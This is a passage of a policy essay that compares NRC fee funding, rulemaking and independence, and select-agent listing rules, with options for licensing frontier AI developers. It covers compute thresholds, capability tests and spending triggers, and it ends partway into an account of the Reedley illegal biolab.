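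For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the NRC had a budget of $971.5 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It planned to collect $818.8 million of that, or 84%, in fees. About $188 million would come from charges for particular reviews and inspections, at $337 an hour. The other $631 million would come from annual fees, which pay for work that no single company requested, such as research, rule-writing and contested hearings. Each of 95 reactors owes the same $5.55 million, plus $325,000 towards spent fuel and decommissioning. (The 95 include Palisades, which counted as an operating plant again before it had reopened.)

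The NRC sets its hourly rate by adding up salaries, support and overheads, $788.9 million in all, and dividing by the 2.34 million hours it expects its direct staff to spend on regulatory work. Those staff fill 1,582 full-time positions, and their pay and benefits make up less than half of the total. Under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, applicants for advanced reactors have paid only for the reactor programme's direct staff since October 2025. Their rate is now $154 an hour, and the discount lasts until September 2030. A review of 250,000 hours, about as long as NuScale's, would cost $84 million at the full rate and $39 million at the reduced one, excluding contractors.

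The Federal Select Agent Program does not charge laboratories to register. Congress funds it through the budgets of the CDC and the Department of Agriculture. Many registered laboratories are public, so fees would often just move money from one public body to another. A laboratory might also leave samples undeclared to avoid a fee. But without fees, the programme has to compete for money with everything else those budgets cover.

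### What fee funding protects

Supporters of fees usually argue that they protect a regulator from budget cuts, because the government saves almost nothing by cutting a budget that licensees repay. Fees also make it easier for Congress to approve spending on specialists.

However, Congress still sets the NRC's total budget every year. In 1998, when licensees were already paying nearly all of it, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut it by a third unless the agency changed how it oversaw reactors. As Longstreth and colleagues recount, utilities had complained for years that inspectors made demands beyond the rules. The NRC suspended its old grading system and in 2000 introduced the Reactor Oversight Process. The utilities had won this change through Congress, without withholding any fees. The pressure may well have improved inspection, since a former director of nuclear safety at the Union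 of Concerned Scientists praised the new process.

Fees did not protect the staff either. In 2025 the administration offered federal employees months of pay if they agreed to resign, and the offer included NRC staff even though licensees cover most of their salaries. Largely as a result, the agency expected to lose 121 direct positions, or 7%, in a year when its total budget rose by $27 million. Its hourly rate rose by 6%, mainly because it had to spread almost the same overheads over fewer hours of work.

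Fee funding also ties the regulator to the fortunes of one industry. The NRC expected many new reactors, so between 2005 and 2010 its budget grew from $669 million to over $1 billion and its staff from 3,100 to more than 4,000. Utilities applied to build 28 reactors. Then cheap shale gas, a recession and the Fukushima accident ended most of those plans, and by 2014 the NRC was shrinking again. Annual fees cover the costs that applicants' fees do not, so the owners of existing reactors paid for much of the unused capacity.

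Reactor operators can face higher annual fees when the NRC becomes more efficient. In 2026 the NRC expected $15.5 million less from hourly charges on reactors, partly because it was renewing licences with fewer staff hours. The end of NuScale's second review and a government shutdown also reduced the total. This drop helped raise the annual fee for every reactor by about 4%.

Applicants with new designs pay for the NRC to learn about their technology. Longstreth and colleagues want Congress to fund much more of the NRC's budget from general taxation, as it does for most agencies. The ADVANCE Act's discount is a sensible compromise, because taxpayers now cover some of the cost of this learning while the owners of working reactors still pay for their own supervision.

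### The order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against remote risks. He gave the agency 18 months to revise its regulations wholesale. He also demanded fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, staff cuts outside reactor licensing and a less burdensome inspection programme. An official from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, worked with the NRC on the new rules.

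An order from February 2025 had already made independent agencies such as the NRC submit significant regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a part of the White House. Before formally proposing a rule, the NRC used to publish draft wording and revise it after hearing from companies and critics. It can no longer do this, and the public usually has about 30 days to comment once a rule is proposed. White House review can also be slow. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that favours advanced reactors, found that by 1 September the office had held one final NRC rule for 358 days. The rule concerned credit ratings, so the delay suggests neglect more than a dispute about safety.

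In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. The 1974 Act that created the NRC lets the president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said Trump had given no cause. Three weeks earlier the Supreme Court had let Trump keep members of two other agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals, so the legal protection already looked weak. Having five commissioners instead of one administrator offers little protection from political pressure if the president can dismiss any of them.

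The staff losses may matter more from day to day. Longstreth and colleagues cite a report that over 10% of the workforce left in the first year of Trump's term, through buyouts, resignations and firings. At an NRC conference in 2026, several commissioners said they needed more people and that private companies were recruiting the same candidates. The government's push for more reactors increases the NRC's workload and also helps reactor companies grow, which draws staff away from the agency.

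### Which rules were final by December 2026

At one point in 2026, the NRC reported that it had finished five of 27 planned rule changes and proposed another seven. By early December the main ones stood as follows:

| Subject | Stage | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of practice | Final, November 2025 | Rescinds some procedural rules |
| Expiry dates | Final | Adds conditional end dates to some rules, including one on aircraft impact |
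| Part 53 | Final, March 2026 | Adds a licensing route for any reactor technology |
| Fees | Final, June 2026 | Caps the bill for each application |
| Government test data | Final, October 2026 | Lets applicants cite tests of demonstration reactors |
| Contested hearings | Final, in force 3 December 2026 | Sets three tracks with target dates |
| Advisory committee | Direct final rule, announced November 2026 | Limits reviews to novel or safety-significant issues |
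| Licensing, siting and radiation | Proposed, July 2026 | Revises most stages of a plant's life |
| Licensing and oversight | Proposed, September 2026 | Cuts requirements for existing plants and new applicants |

The two largest proposals do not appear to have been final when the 18 months ended on 23 November. In October, the NRC called its rule on test data the first major change to reactor regulations finished under the order (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test*, 2026). The rule covers reactors that other departments have authorised. An applicant must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how its commercial plant differs from the one the government tested.

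The agency saved time partly by seeking less public comment. It issued the first rule without asking for comments, although Morgan Lewis, a law firm, thought one of the changes seemed to affect the public interest. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), the NRC can issue a "direct final rule", which has a shorter procedure, when it believes a change is noncontroversial. It used this procedure to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Longstreth and colleagues recommended a similar change, and Newsroom America quotes the committee's chairman endorsing this one. But the NRC should hold an ordinary comment period before reducing what outside experts examine, even if most of them agree.

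The fee caps are one way the order puts pressure on the staff. Since 1 October, the NRC has set a maximum fee for each application on accepting it as complete. It can raise the cap only if the applicant causes substantial delay or extra work through something within the applicant's control, and the NRC is not responsible. If a review costs more than the cap, the staff continue it, but neither the applicant nor other licensees pay the excess. The NRC says it does not expect this to happen.

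Some commenters warned that reviewers would hesitate to pursue questions that might exceed the cap, and that applicants could respond slowly. The NRC replied that caps would push its staff to find serious problems early. That will probably happen with familiar designs, but in a new design a serious problem can emerge late, as NuScale's trouble with uneven boron did. The engineer who finds it would then need hours that nobody has agreed to pay for. The staff could protect themselves by taking longer to accept applications, which would delay the start of the clock. Longstreth and colleagues report that other agencies with short deadlines and too few people have done this.

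### Speed, proportion and the critics

Supporters of the changes can point to quicker reviews. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget. An engineer at Southern Company described a "fundamental change" in how the agency deals with utilities. In early data on applications to raise the power of existing reactors, staff effort fell by 45% and about 90% of reviews ended sooner than expected.

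The May 2025 order is only partly responsible for the two improvements, which both began under the previous administration, when Congress was already pressing for speed. TerraPower applied in March 2024, and the NRC began holding workshops on power increases that year. This timing suggests that the NRC could become faster without losing a commissioner or a tenth of its staff.

The second argument is that rules should be proportionate to risk. Burning coal causes far more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power, so a rule that prevents a very small radiation risk can do harm if it keeps a coal plant open. The ADVANCE Act required the NRC to update its mission so as not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily, and the new mission statement refers to "enabling" safe use. This is a fair correction for an agency that once counted only the risks of the plants it approved, but it also moves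 the NRC somewhat closer to the promotional role that Congress took away from its predecessor in 1974. Rita Baranwal, an executive at the reactor developer Radiant, said in 2026 that dealing with the NRC now "feels like a partnership". Members of the public might reasonably worry about that, though applicants have good reason to welcome it.

Guerra and Khlaaf make the critics' case in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, which often criticises large AI companies. They say these companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028, although one large reactor supplies about 1 gigawatt and takes 10 to 20 years to develop. They argue that this impossible timetable is putting pressure on regulators to weaken safety standards, and that politicians use talk of an AI arms race to justify making those regulators less independent. They also see a conflict of interest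 in AI companies investing in the reactor developers that will supply them.

Two of the standards they defend concern low doses of radiation. The linear no-threshold model assumes that every dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The second standard, which follows from the model, requires plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the model and replace the second standard with a graded approach. It estimated that the change would save the industry $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to reactors, each would save about $100,000, compared with the $5.9 million it pays in annual fees. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour most of the reforms, doubt that such a small gain justifies the possible loss of public confidence.

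So far the NRC has loosened this protection less than Guerra and Khlaaf feared. They also blame the AI industry too much, because Congress passed the 2019 and 2024 reforms with votes from both parties and for several reasons, including climate change and energy security. Their point about independence has held up better, since a president who wants reactors built quickly now reviews the NRC's rules and has dismissed one of its members.

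### Ten million dollars for AI

The Commerce Department's centre for evaluating advanced AI, CAISI, has never had the kind of independence that the NRC is losing. It also gets only as much money in a year as the NRC spends in four days. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

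In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The story relies on two anonymous former officials. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to that report, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the White House science adviser and the national cyber director to help manage the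 centre six months earlier.

Some people see an advantage in this, since officials near the president might get more attention and a larger budget. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. The published evidence does not show that this has happened, but outsiders have no way to find out because the centre no longer publishes its results. The informal arrangement also leaves few records for Congress to request.

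### Fees and salaries for an AI regulator

The draft Great American AI Act would have given the centre much more money. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from independent verification organisations and large developers. Spread over a dozen developers, the $100 million is about $8 million each. The NRC's budget is roughly $10 million per reactor, though some of it pays for other work. The proposed sum is therefore reasonable for the task, but Congress would still have to appropriate it every year.

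Fees could provide part of an AI regulator's funding, and the NRC's experience suggests an annual fee on each developer. If the regulator instead charged mainly for each model it reviewed, its income would fall whenever developers kept their models in-house, and it would have a reason to prefer a system with many reviews over one with fewer and better ones. An annual fee avoids both problems. It should rise with the company's spending on AI so that it does not add to the incumbents' advantage.

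An AI regulator funded by fees from so few developers would have to cut staff or charge the rest noticeably more if one large developer failed or merged with another. The NRC, by contrast, can spread its costs over 95 reactors. Congress could let an AI regulator build up a reserve in good years to cover the loss of a payer, or a collapse in AI investment like the collapse in plans for new reactors after 2010.

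Salaries are a harder problem. Ordinary federal pay stops just under $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares. The draft bill would let the centre pay technical experts above the usual scale, which would narrow the gap but not close it. A regulator can also attract staff in other ways. From 2009 to 2011 the NRC's employees rated it the best place to work in the federal government, although most could have earned more in industry. An AI centre could offer early access to every company's models and some influence over what happens to them. As long as it keeps its reports private, though, it will have less to offer researchers who want to publish their findings.

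An industry-funded body could set salaries outside the federal pay scale. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

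A FINRA for AI would be considerably stronger than INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, which cannot fine anyone. It could also hire quickly and pay well. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, most of them too small to influence it, and members of the public outnumber industry representatives on its board. In a body with a dozen members, two or three companies might supply most of the money and nearly all the expertise. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit also held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A private AI regulator would likewise need a government agency behind it, with enough knowledge to judge whether an order to stop a model was justified. Congress would then have to pay for the expertise that the private regulator was meant to provide.

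### Hiring before licensing

Nuclear history suggests that a government can build expertise before it has an independent regulator. When the NRC opened in 1975, it took over the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, an agency with an open conflict of interest. They already knew how to review a reactor, so the NRC did not have to start licensing from scratch. But some of them kept the promotional outlook that the Kemeny Commission later criticised.

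Keeping CAISSI small until Congress agrees on an ideal structure would therefore be a mistake. Tests, secure computers and experienced evaluators take years to assemble, and they will be useful to whichever body regulates AI. Waiting would leave officials to make decisions like those of June 2026 with even less knowledge.

A centre that only gives advice can do limited damage if politicians control it, because companies do not need its permission. If it could refuse a licence, the White House could use it to hold up one developer and clear another. Before Congress grants that power, it should at least give the head of the agency a fixed term, require published reasons for each decision and let developers appeal to a court. The NRC's recent losses show that a fixed term may not stop a determined president, so protection against political control would have to depend more on the published reasons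 and the courts.

The centre needs some of that independence even earlier, because it affects who will work there. Good evaluators can leave for an AI company or METR at any time. They have little reason to stay at a centre that loses two directors in a few months and does not publish what they find. Congress could require the centre to release its evaluations, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets, long before deciding whether to license anyone.

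## The select-agent list and compute thresholds: what triggers a licence

Before any agency can license AI developers, Congress has to define who needs a licence. A dangerous developer that the definition misses won't be inspected, however good the inspectors are. The select-agent programme uses a list of pathogens and toxins, and the NRC uses a physical definition of a reactor and its fuel. Most AI laws so far use a compute threshold, which is a set number of calculations performed while training a model.

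### How a microbe gets onto the list

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* names 63 organisms and toxins, including the viruses that cause Ebola and smallpox, ricin, and a few crop pathogens. Fifteen of them are in Tier 1. A laboratory finds out whether it must register by checking whether it holds anything on the list.

Two departments decide which agents to list. According to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the CDC, must consider how an agent affects human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. HHS may add other criteria, such as the burden an outbreak would put on hospitals. The Department of Agriculture applies a similar test to threats to animals and plants. Since 2018 it has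 also had to consider whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off. Both departments must review their lists at least every two years.

A list that went by name alone would cover too much, since vaccine researchers often work with strains too weak to cause serious disease. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* explains that an institution can ask the programme to exclude such a strain, and that officials then consult experts and published studies. The exclusion ends if someone restores the strain's virulence. An AI law that exempted models with reliable safeguards would likewise need to end the exemption if someone removed the safeguards, because people who have a model's weights can often do so cheaply.

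Toxins also have quantity limits. An investigator may keep up to 200 milligrams of conotoxins (from cone snails) without registering. A limit by weight works because a toxin, unlike a bacterium, does not multiply.

### The removals of December 2024

In December 2024 the two departments removed five agents from the list, effective 16 January 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*). Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. The other two were African horse sickness virus and an organism that causes downy mildew in maize and sugar cane.

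HHS removed *Brucella* because the disease it causes rarely kills people or spreads between them, and it responds to antibiotics. Researchers, state veterinarians and livestock groups had complained that the rules were slowing work on better tests and on vaccines for wildlife, and some thought the rules were discouraging scientists from entering the field. Of the 335 comments the CDC received in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of the three listed species.

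The horse virus was more contentious. One commenter pointed out that it kills many of the horses it infects, that insects able to carry it live in the United States, and that no vaccine was available there. USDA replied in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) that the law also requires it to consider whether anyone is likely to use a pathogen as a weapon. It thought this unlikely because the virus needs insects to spread, and vaccines exist abroad. The list therefore depends partly on a judgement about attackers that laboratory tests cannot settle.

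The review began in March 2020 and took nearly five years, although the law requires one every two years. The delay did little harm to public safety, since *Brucella* did not become more dangerous in the meantime. AI models change much more in that time. When the review began, OpenAI's best public language model was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page. By the time it ended, OpenAI was selling o1, which could work through difficult problems in mathematics and programming.

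### Horsepox, hybrids and the limits of names

In January 2018 a team at the University of Alberta, in Canada, published its method for recreating horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed had died out in nature. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not on the American select-agent list, which is reasonable because nobody considers it a serious danger to people. But critics worried about smallpox itself, because the publication suggested that a skilled group could recreate it too.

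Adding horsepox to the list would not have answered this objection. The select-agent rules control who holds a pathogen, while the danger here came from published knowledge. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a similar problem in AI. If a developer fails to protect a powerful training method, a foreign government could steal it and build its own models. A law that covered only the developer's models would not address this.

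A more direct gap involved coronaviruses. The list includes the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak but not SARS-CoV-2, which caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and until November 2021 no select-agent rule covered certain hybrids of the two. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) added these hybrids because the agency could not predict how infectious or harmful they would be. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and CDC took comments afterwards. It also required laboratories to get approval before trying to create such a virus, much as a development licence would require AI companies to apply before training.

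Two of the three commenters asked what exactly the new entry covered, and the CDC agreed that the entry needed clearer definitions. By September 2022 no laboratory had applied to work with the hybrids, according to the Federal Register (2023). The rule may have deterred researchers, or perhaps none had wanted to do the work.

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University reported that they had made a hybrid of two variants of SARS-CoV-2. The 2021 entry did not apply, because neither parent was on the list. Eight of the ten mice infected with the hybrid died. After alarmed press reports, the university said the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain, which had killed all the mice in the same experiment. Critics compared it with its other parent, the Omicron variant, which had killed none. Federal officials complained that nobody had consulted them. The university said that it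 had used its own money and that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work.

Both sides described the same results but disagreed about the baseline. Any law that regulates "more dangerous" organisms or models has to specify what they are more dangerous than. The FRONTIER Act does this for weapons by counting only help from a model that "is not publicly available".

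A regulator could do without a list of named agents if it could predict how dangerous an organism is from its genetic sequence. The National Academies concluded in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) that nobody could do this reliably, or would be able to in the foreseeable future, because an organism's effects depend on many genes acting together and on the host it infects. The report suggested using sequences for the easier task of deciding whether a sample belongs to an agent already on the list. Similarly, an AI model's weights describe it completely, but people still have to run the model to find out what it can do.

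A U.S. policy introduced in July 2026 defines some research by its effects. It ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a pathogen better at causing disease, spreading or infecting new hosts. Scientists must keep checking whether their projects meet that definition. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a society of microbiologists that calls the categories broad and fears they will obstruct work on outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules find the wording vague. The policy can cover an organism that nobody has named, but scientists cannot check their compliance against a list. For now, it does not cover privately funded work.

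### Grams of uranium

Nuclear law has a much clearer trigger. Any device designed to sustain a fission chain reaction, other than a weapon, counts as a reactor. A civilian owner needs a licence for it, whether it powers a city or belongs to a university.

For fuel, the quantity helps determine who does the licensing. In most states the state government can license small holdings. The NRC takes over above 350 grams of uranium-235, 200 grams of uranium-233 or 200 grams of plutonium. Someone who holds a mixture adds up the fractions:

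uranium-235/350 + uranium-233/200 + plutonium/200

A holder needs an NRC licence if the fractions it holds of each material's limit add up to more than 1. A laboratory with 175 grams of uranium-235 and 100 grams of plutonium has half of each limit, so its total is exactly 1, and one more gram of either would require a licence.

These limits have lasted because the physical properties of uranium-235 have not changed since 1954, and an inspector can measure how much of it is in a container. But new technology can fall outside a physical definition. Fusion machines do not use fission, and in 2023 the NRC chose to regulate them under its lighter rules for radioactive materials.

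### The numbers in AI laws

The closest thing AI has to a gram of uranium is an operation, a single calculation such as a multiplication. For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number of operations in training:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses at a time, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in its training text. A model with 500 billion weights and 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations to train, which would take 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days at 40% of full speed.

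| Law or bill | Training compute | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No test |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No test |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10^26 | "Large" and "very large" tiers |

None of these thresholds triggers a licence. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report to the government. In the European Union, officials presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate and reduce that risk. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing one.

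No experiment has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the number as a rough proxy. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used this threshold to target the generation of models after GPT-4.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer that crosses the compute threshold to make basic disclosures and report incidents. The developer becomes "large" if, over the previous three years, it has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It becomes "very large", and must hire a licensed evaluator, if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The bill counts affiliated companies together, so a developer cannot avoid these tiers by splitting itself up. But because each tier requires both revenue and spending, a research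 company that spent $10 billion on powerful models and sold almost nothing would be in neither, even if it used the models every day.

### How a capable model gets under the line

Suppose that a model needs 10^26 operations of training before it can break into hospital networks unaided. Researchers then find better training methods, and the computation needed for the same ability halves three times:

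10^26 → 5×10^25 → 2.5×10^25 → 1.25×10^25

A developer can now build an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the computation, 1.25×10^25 operations, which is below a 10^26 threshold. That is still above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but one more halving, to 6.25×10^24, would put the model below that threshold too.

This could happen quickly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, it falls to an eighth in two years, the longest the FRONTIER Act allows between reviews of its threshold. But under the bill the under secretary of commerce can only raise the threshold, and must take account of more efficient algorithms when reviewing it, although they are the main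 reason to lower it. A threshold that can only rise does protect small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover the model in the example.

A training-compute threshold also excludes the computation used to run a model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on many problems when it has longer to work on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that the smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although it beat many frontier models at programming. People can also run many copies of a small model together without increasing its training compute.

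Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is cheaper still, and the small model picks up some of the large one's abilities. The FRONTIER Act does not count the operations that went into the large model towards the small one's total, because the developer has not modified the large model. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

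A rule for counting training computation is hard to draft. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers had to restart. The EU includes computation used to generate artificial data. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower task. That seems sensible for OpenAI or Google, but it might make a university group a frontier developer after a few hours spent fine-tuning a large downloaded model. Companies near the threshold would also have a reason to interpret every unclear case in their favour, and regulators would spend time checking their calculations.

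### Testing for dangerous abilities

A law could instead require a licence for any model that shows a particular ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. This would cover efficient models, distilled models and models that improve when given more time to work, but not a huge model that only predicts the weather.

A capability trigger can't apply until somebody has found the ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a bad test result brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to test, or not to publish what it finds. The public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks, so everyone could end up knowing less. Abilities also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a capability trigger would often come too late, as a release licence would.

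Tests can also miss an AI model's abilities, which a better prompt or an extra tool may later reveal. The select-agent programme has an advantage here because once scientists have identified a bacterium as *Yersinia pestis*, which causes plague, the laboratory's duties do not depend on how well it tests each new vial.

### Licensing the developer by its spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers, using a characteristic of the company as the trigger. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The FRONTIER Act's "large" tier starts at $1 billion over three years, so its spending test reaches companies that spend about a third as much per year.

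They compare AI developers to banks. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's loans can become riskier overnight if its managers change how they work, so the government supervises the whole bank. AI developers keep changing their models and how they run them, and some dangers, such as a disloyal employee or a careless monitoring system, have little to do with any one model. A company's budget also changes more slowly than its technology and is easier for legislators to follow.

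This is a good argument for using spending to decide which organisations need a licence. Spending works less well as the only trigger because, like the exemptions for small developers, it would miss a company with $20 million that distilled a stronger model, or downloaded one and removed its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with new risks at the frontier, where five to ten American firms operate, and their proposal suits those risks better than the risks from older abilities that have become cheap.

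### Compute as a first filter

Each trigger has a different weakness:

| Trigger | Certainty | Ways around it | Over-reach | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named pathogens | High for known organisms | Unlisted relatives and hybrids | Can burden useful research, as with *Brucella* | Years, or a day in an emergency |
| Fissile material and reactors | Very high | Few | Small | Rarely necessary |
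| Training compute | High, apart from counting disputes | Efficient training, distillation, more computation in use | Grows as chips get cheaper | Often necessary, and slow if it takes a new law |
| Capability tests | Low | Weak or selective testing | Small if the tests are good | Quick, as tests improve |
| Developer's spending | High | Cheap models from small companies | Large companies with harmless models | Seldom necessary |

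A compute threshold could come to cover far too many models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator that had to license them all would spend much of its time on models well behind the frontier.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler offer the best defence of the threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They would use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what precautions a developer must take. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there are no test results yet. Outsiders can check it roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. Using more compute also costs more, so most small developers fall below the threshold.

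A threshold can be somewhat imprecise if crossing it imposes only a small burden. Congress could require every developer above a fairly low line, perhaps the EU's 10^25, to notify the regulator and let independent evaluators test the model. A developer would need a licence only if the test results were bad or its spending reached the scale that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Since the tests would be compulsory, a company could not avoid a licence by choosing not to test. It could still try to make the tests easy, which is why outsiders should run them.

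Under this arrangement, the efficient model trained with 1.25×10^25 operations would face testing, but a distilled model trained with 10^24 would not. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also catch hundreds of harmless ones, so the regulator would also need the power to designate a particular model below the threshold, as the European Commission can. The CDC used a similar power in 2021, when it put the coronavirus hybrids on the list in a day and took comments afterwards. For AI, this power would need the same safeguards as an emergency order, including written reasons and an appeal to a court.

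## The Reedley laboratory and others that no regulator counted

However well Congress defines which activities need a licence, the regulator still has to find out who is doing them. The Federal Select Agent Program relies mostly on laboratories to apply. In December 2022, the town of Reedley, California, found a laboratory that had never applied to any regulator.

### A garden hose in Reedley

Reedley is a farming town of 26,000 people near Fresno. Its code enforcement officer, Jesalyn Harper, noticed a green garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to have been empty for over a decade. Inside, she found three women in lab coats who seemed to be packing goods for shipment. Further in, she found freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, published in November 2023 by the House select committee on competition with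 the Chinese Communist Party, describes the discovery.

The warehouse belonged to the business of Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen who was living under a false name and was wanted in Canada. His company, Universal Meditech, sold medical test kits. Another outsider had seen how it kept its samples before Harper did. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, a customer who was suing the company inspected its Fresno premises under a court order in mid-2022 and found pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Zhu then moved the company to Reedley and renamed it.

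Local officials returned with a warrant in March 2023. Some vials had pathogen names in English or Mandarin, others had a code for which nobody found the full key, and many had no label. A worker said the mice were engineered to catch and carry the virus that causes Covid-19. County staff later counted 32 refrigerators and freezers, some failing because the building could not supply enough power.

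### Who declined to act

Harper had reported the warehouse to the county and the FBI. About two months later the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed the building held no weapons of mass destruction. Local officials also asked the CDC for help. They told the committee that CDC staff refused to speak to them and sometimes hung up. A CDC team came in May, after the local congressman, Jim Costa, intervened.

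The team read the labels and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, the tuberculosis bacterium and a malaria parasite, none of them select agents. It tested nothing, although local officials offered to pay. One CDC official said in an email that testing was not urgent, because most of what the team could identify was outside the agency's authority or no serious threat to the public. Another official later told the city manager that the CDC could not legally test a sample unless its label named a select agent. The committee found no such law, and noted that the CDC had tested unlabeled suspected anthrax in 2001.

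The CDC told Newsweek that it "strongly disputes" the criticism. In a passage reproduced in Legal Insurrection's *FBI and CDC Slammed for “Dropping the Ball” on Illegal California Biolab*, the agency denied ignoring requests for help and said it had no authority to investigate or seize samples on its own. It may well have lacked that authority, but this does not explain its refusal to test. Reedley's officials already had a court's permission to be in the building and were offering the samples.

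In July, workers clearing the warehouse reported a freezer labelled "Ebola", which is a Tier 1 agent. The sealed bags inside had no such label. A local official emailed the CDC that afternoon, but the workers had destroyed the bags to meet a court deadline before the CDC replied the next morning. No photograph of the label has been found. The label alone is weak evidence that the freezer held Ebola, but a programme that checks only labels will miss anyone who doesn't label their samples.

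Federal prosecutors say that the FDA, the CDC and the FBI traced the mice and pathogens to a failed attempt to make Covid tests, and found no risk to humans. The Covid-test explanation is plausible, since even the committee thought the labelled pathogens other than Ebola did not fit a weapons programme. The finding of no risk is hard to accept because the CDC had left thousands of vials untested.

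In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts, mainly for fraudulently selling more than a million Covid tests and lying to the FDA. None of the counts was for keeping pathogens. His lawyers asked for a new trial in October, and the court set a hearing for 16 November and sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). The city had used a decades-old ordinance to clear the building and then had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the materials it destroyed, according to an article that Rep. Jim Costa's office reposted.

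### The Las Vegas garage

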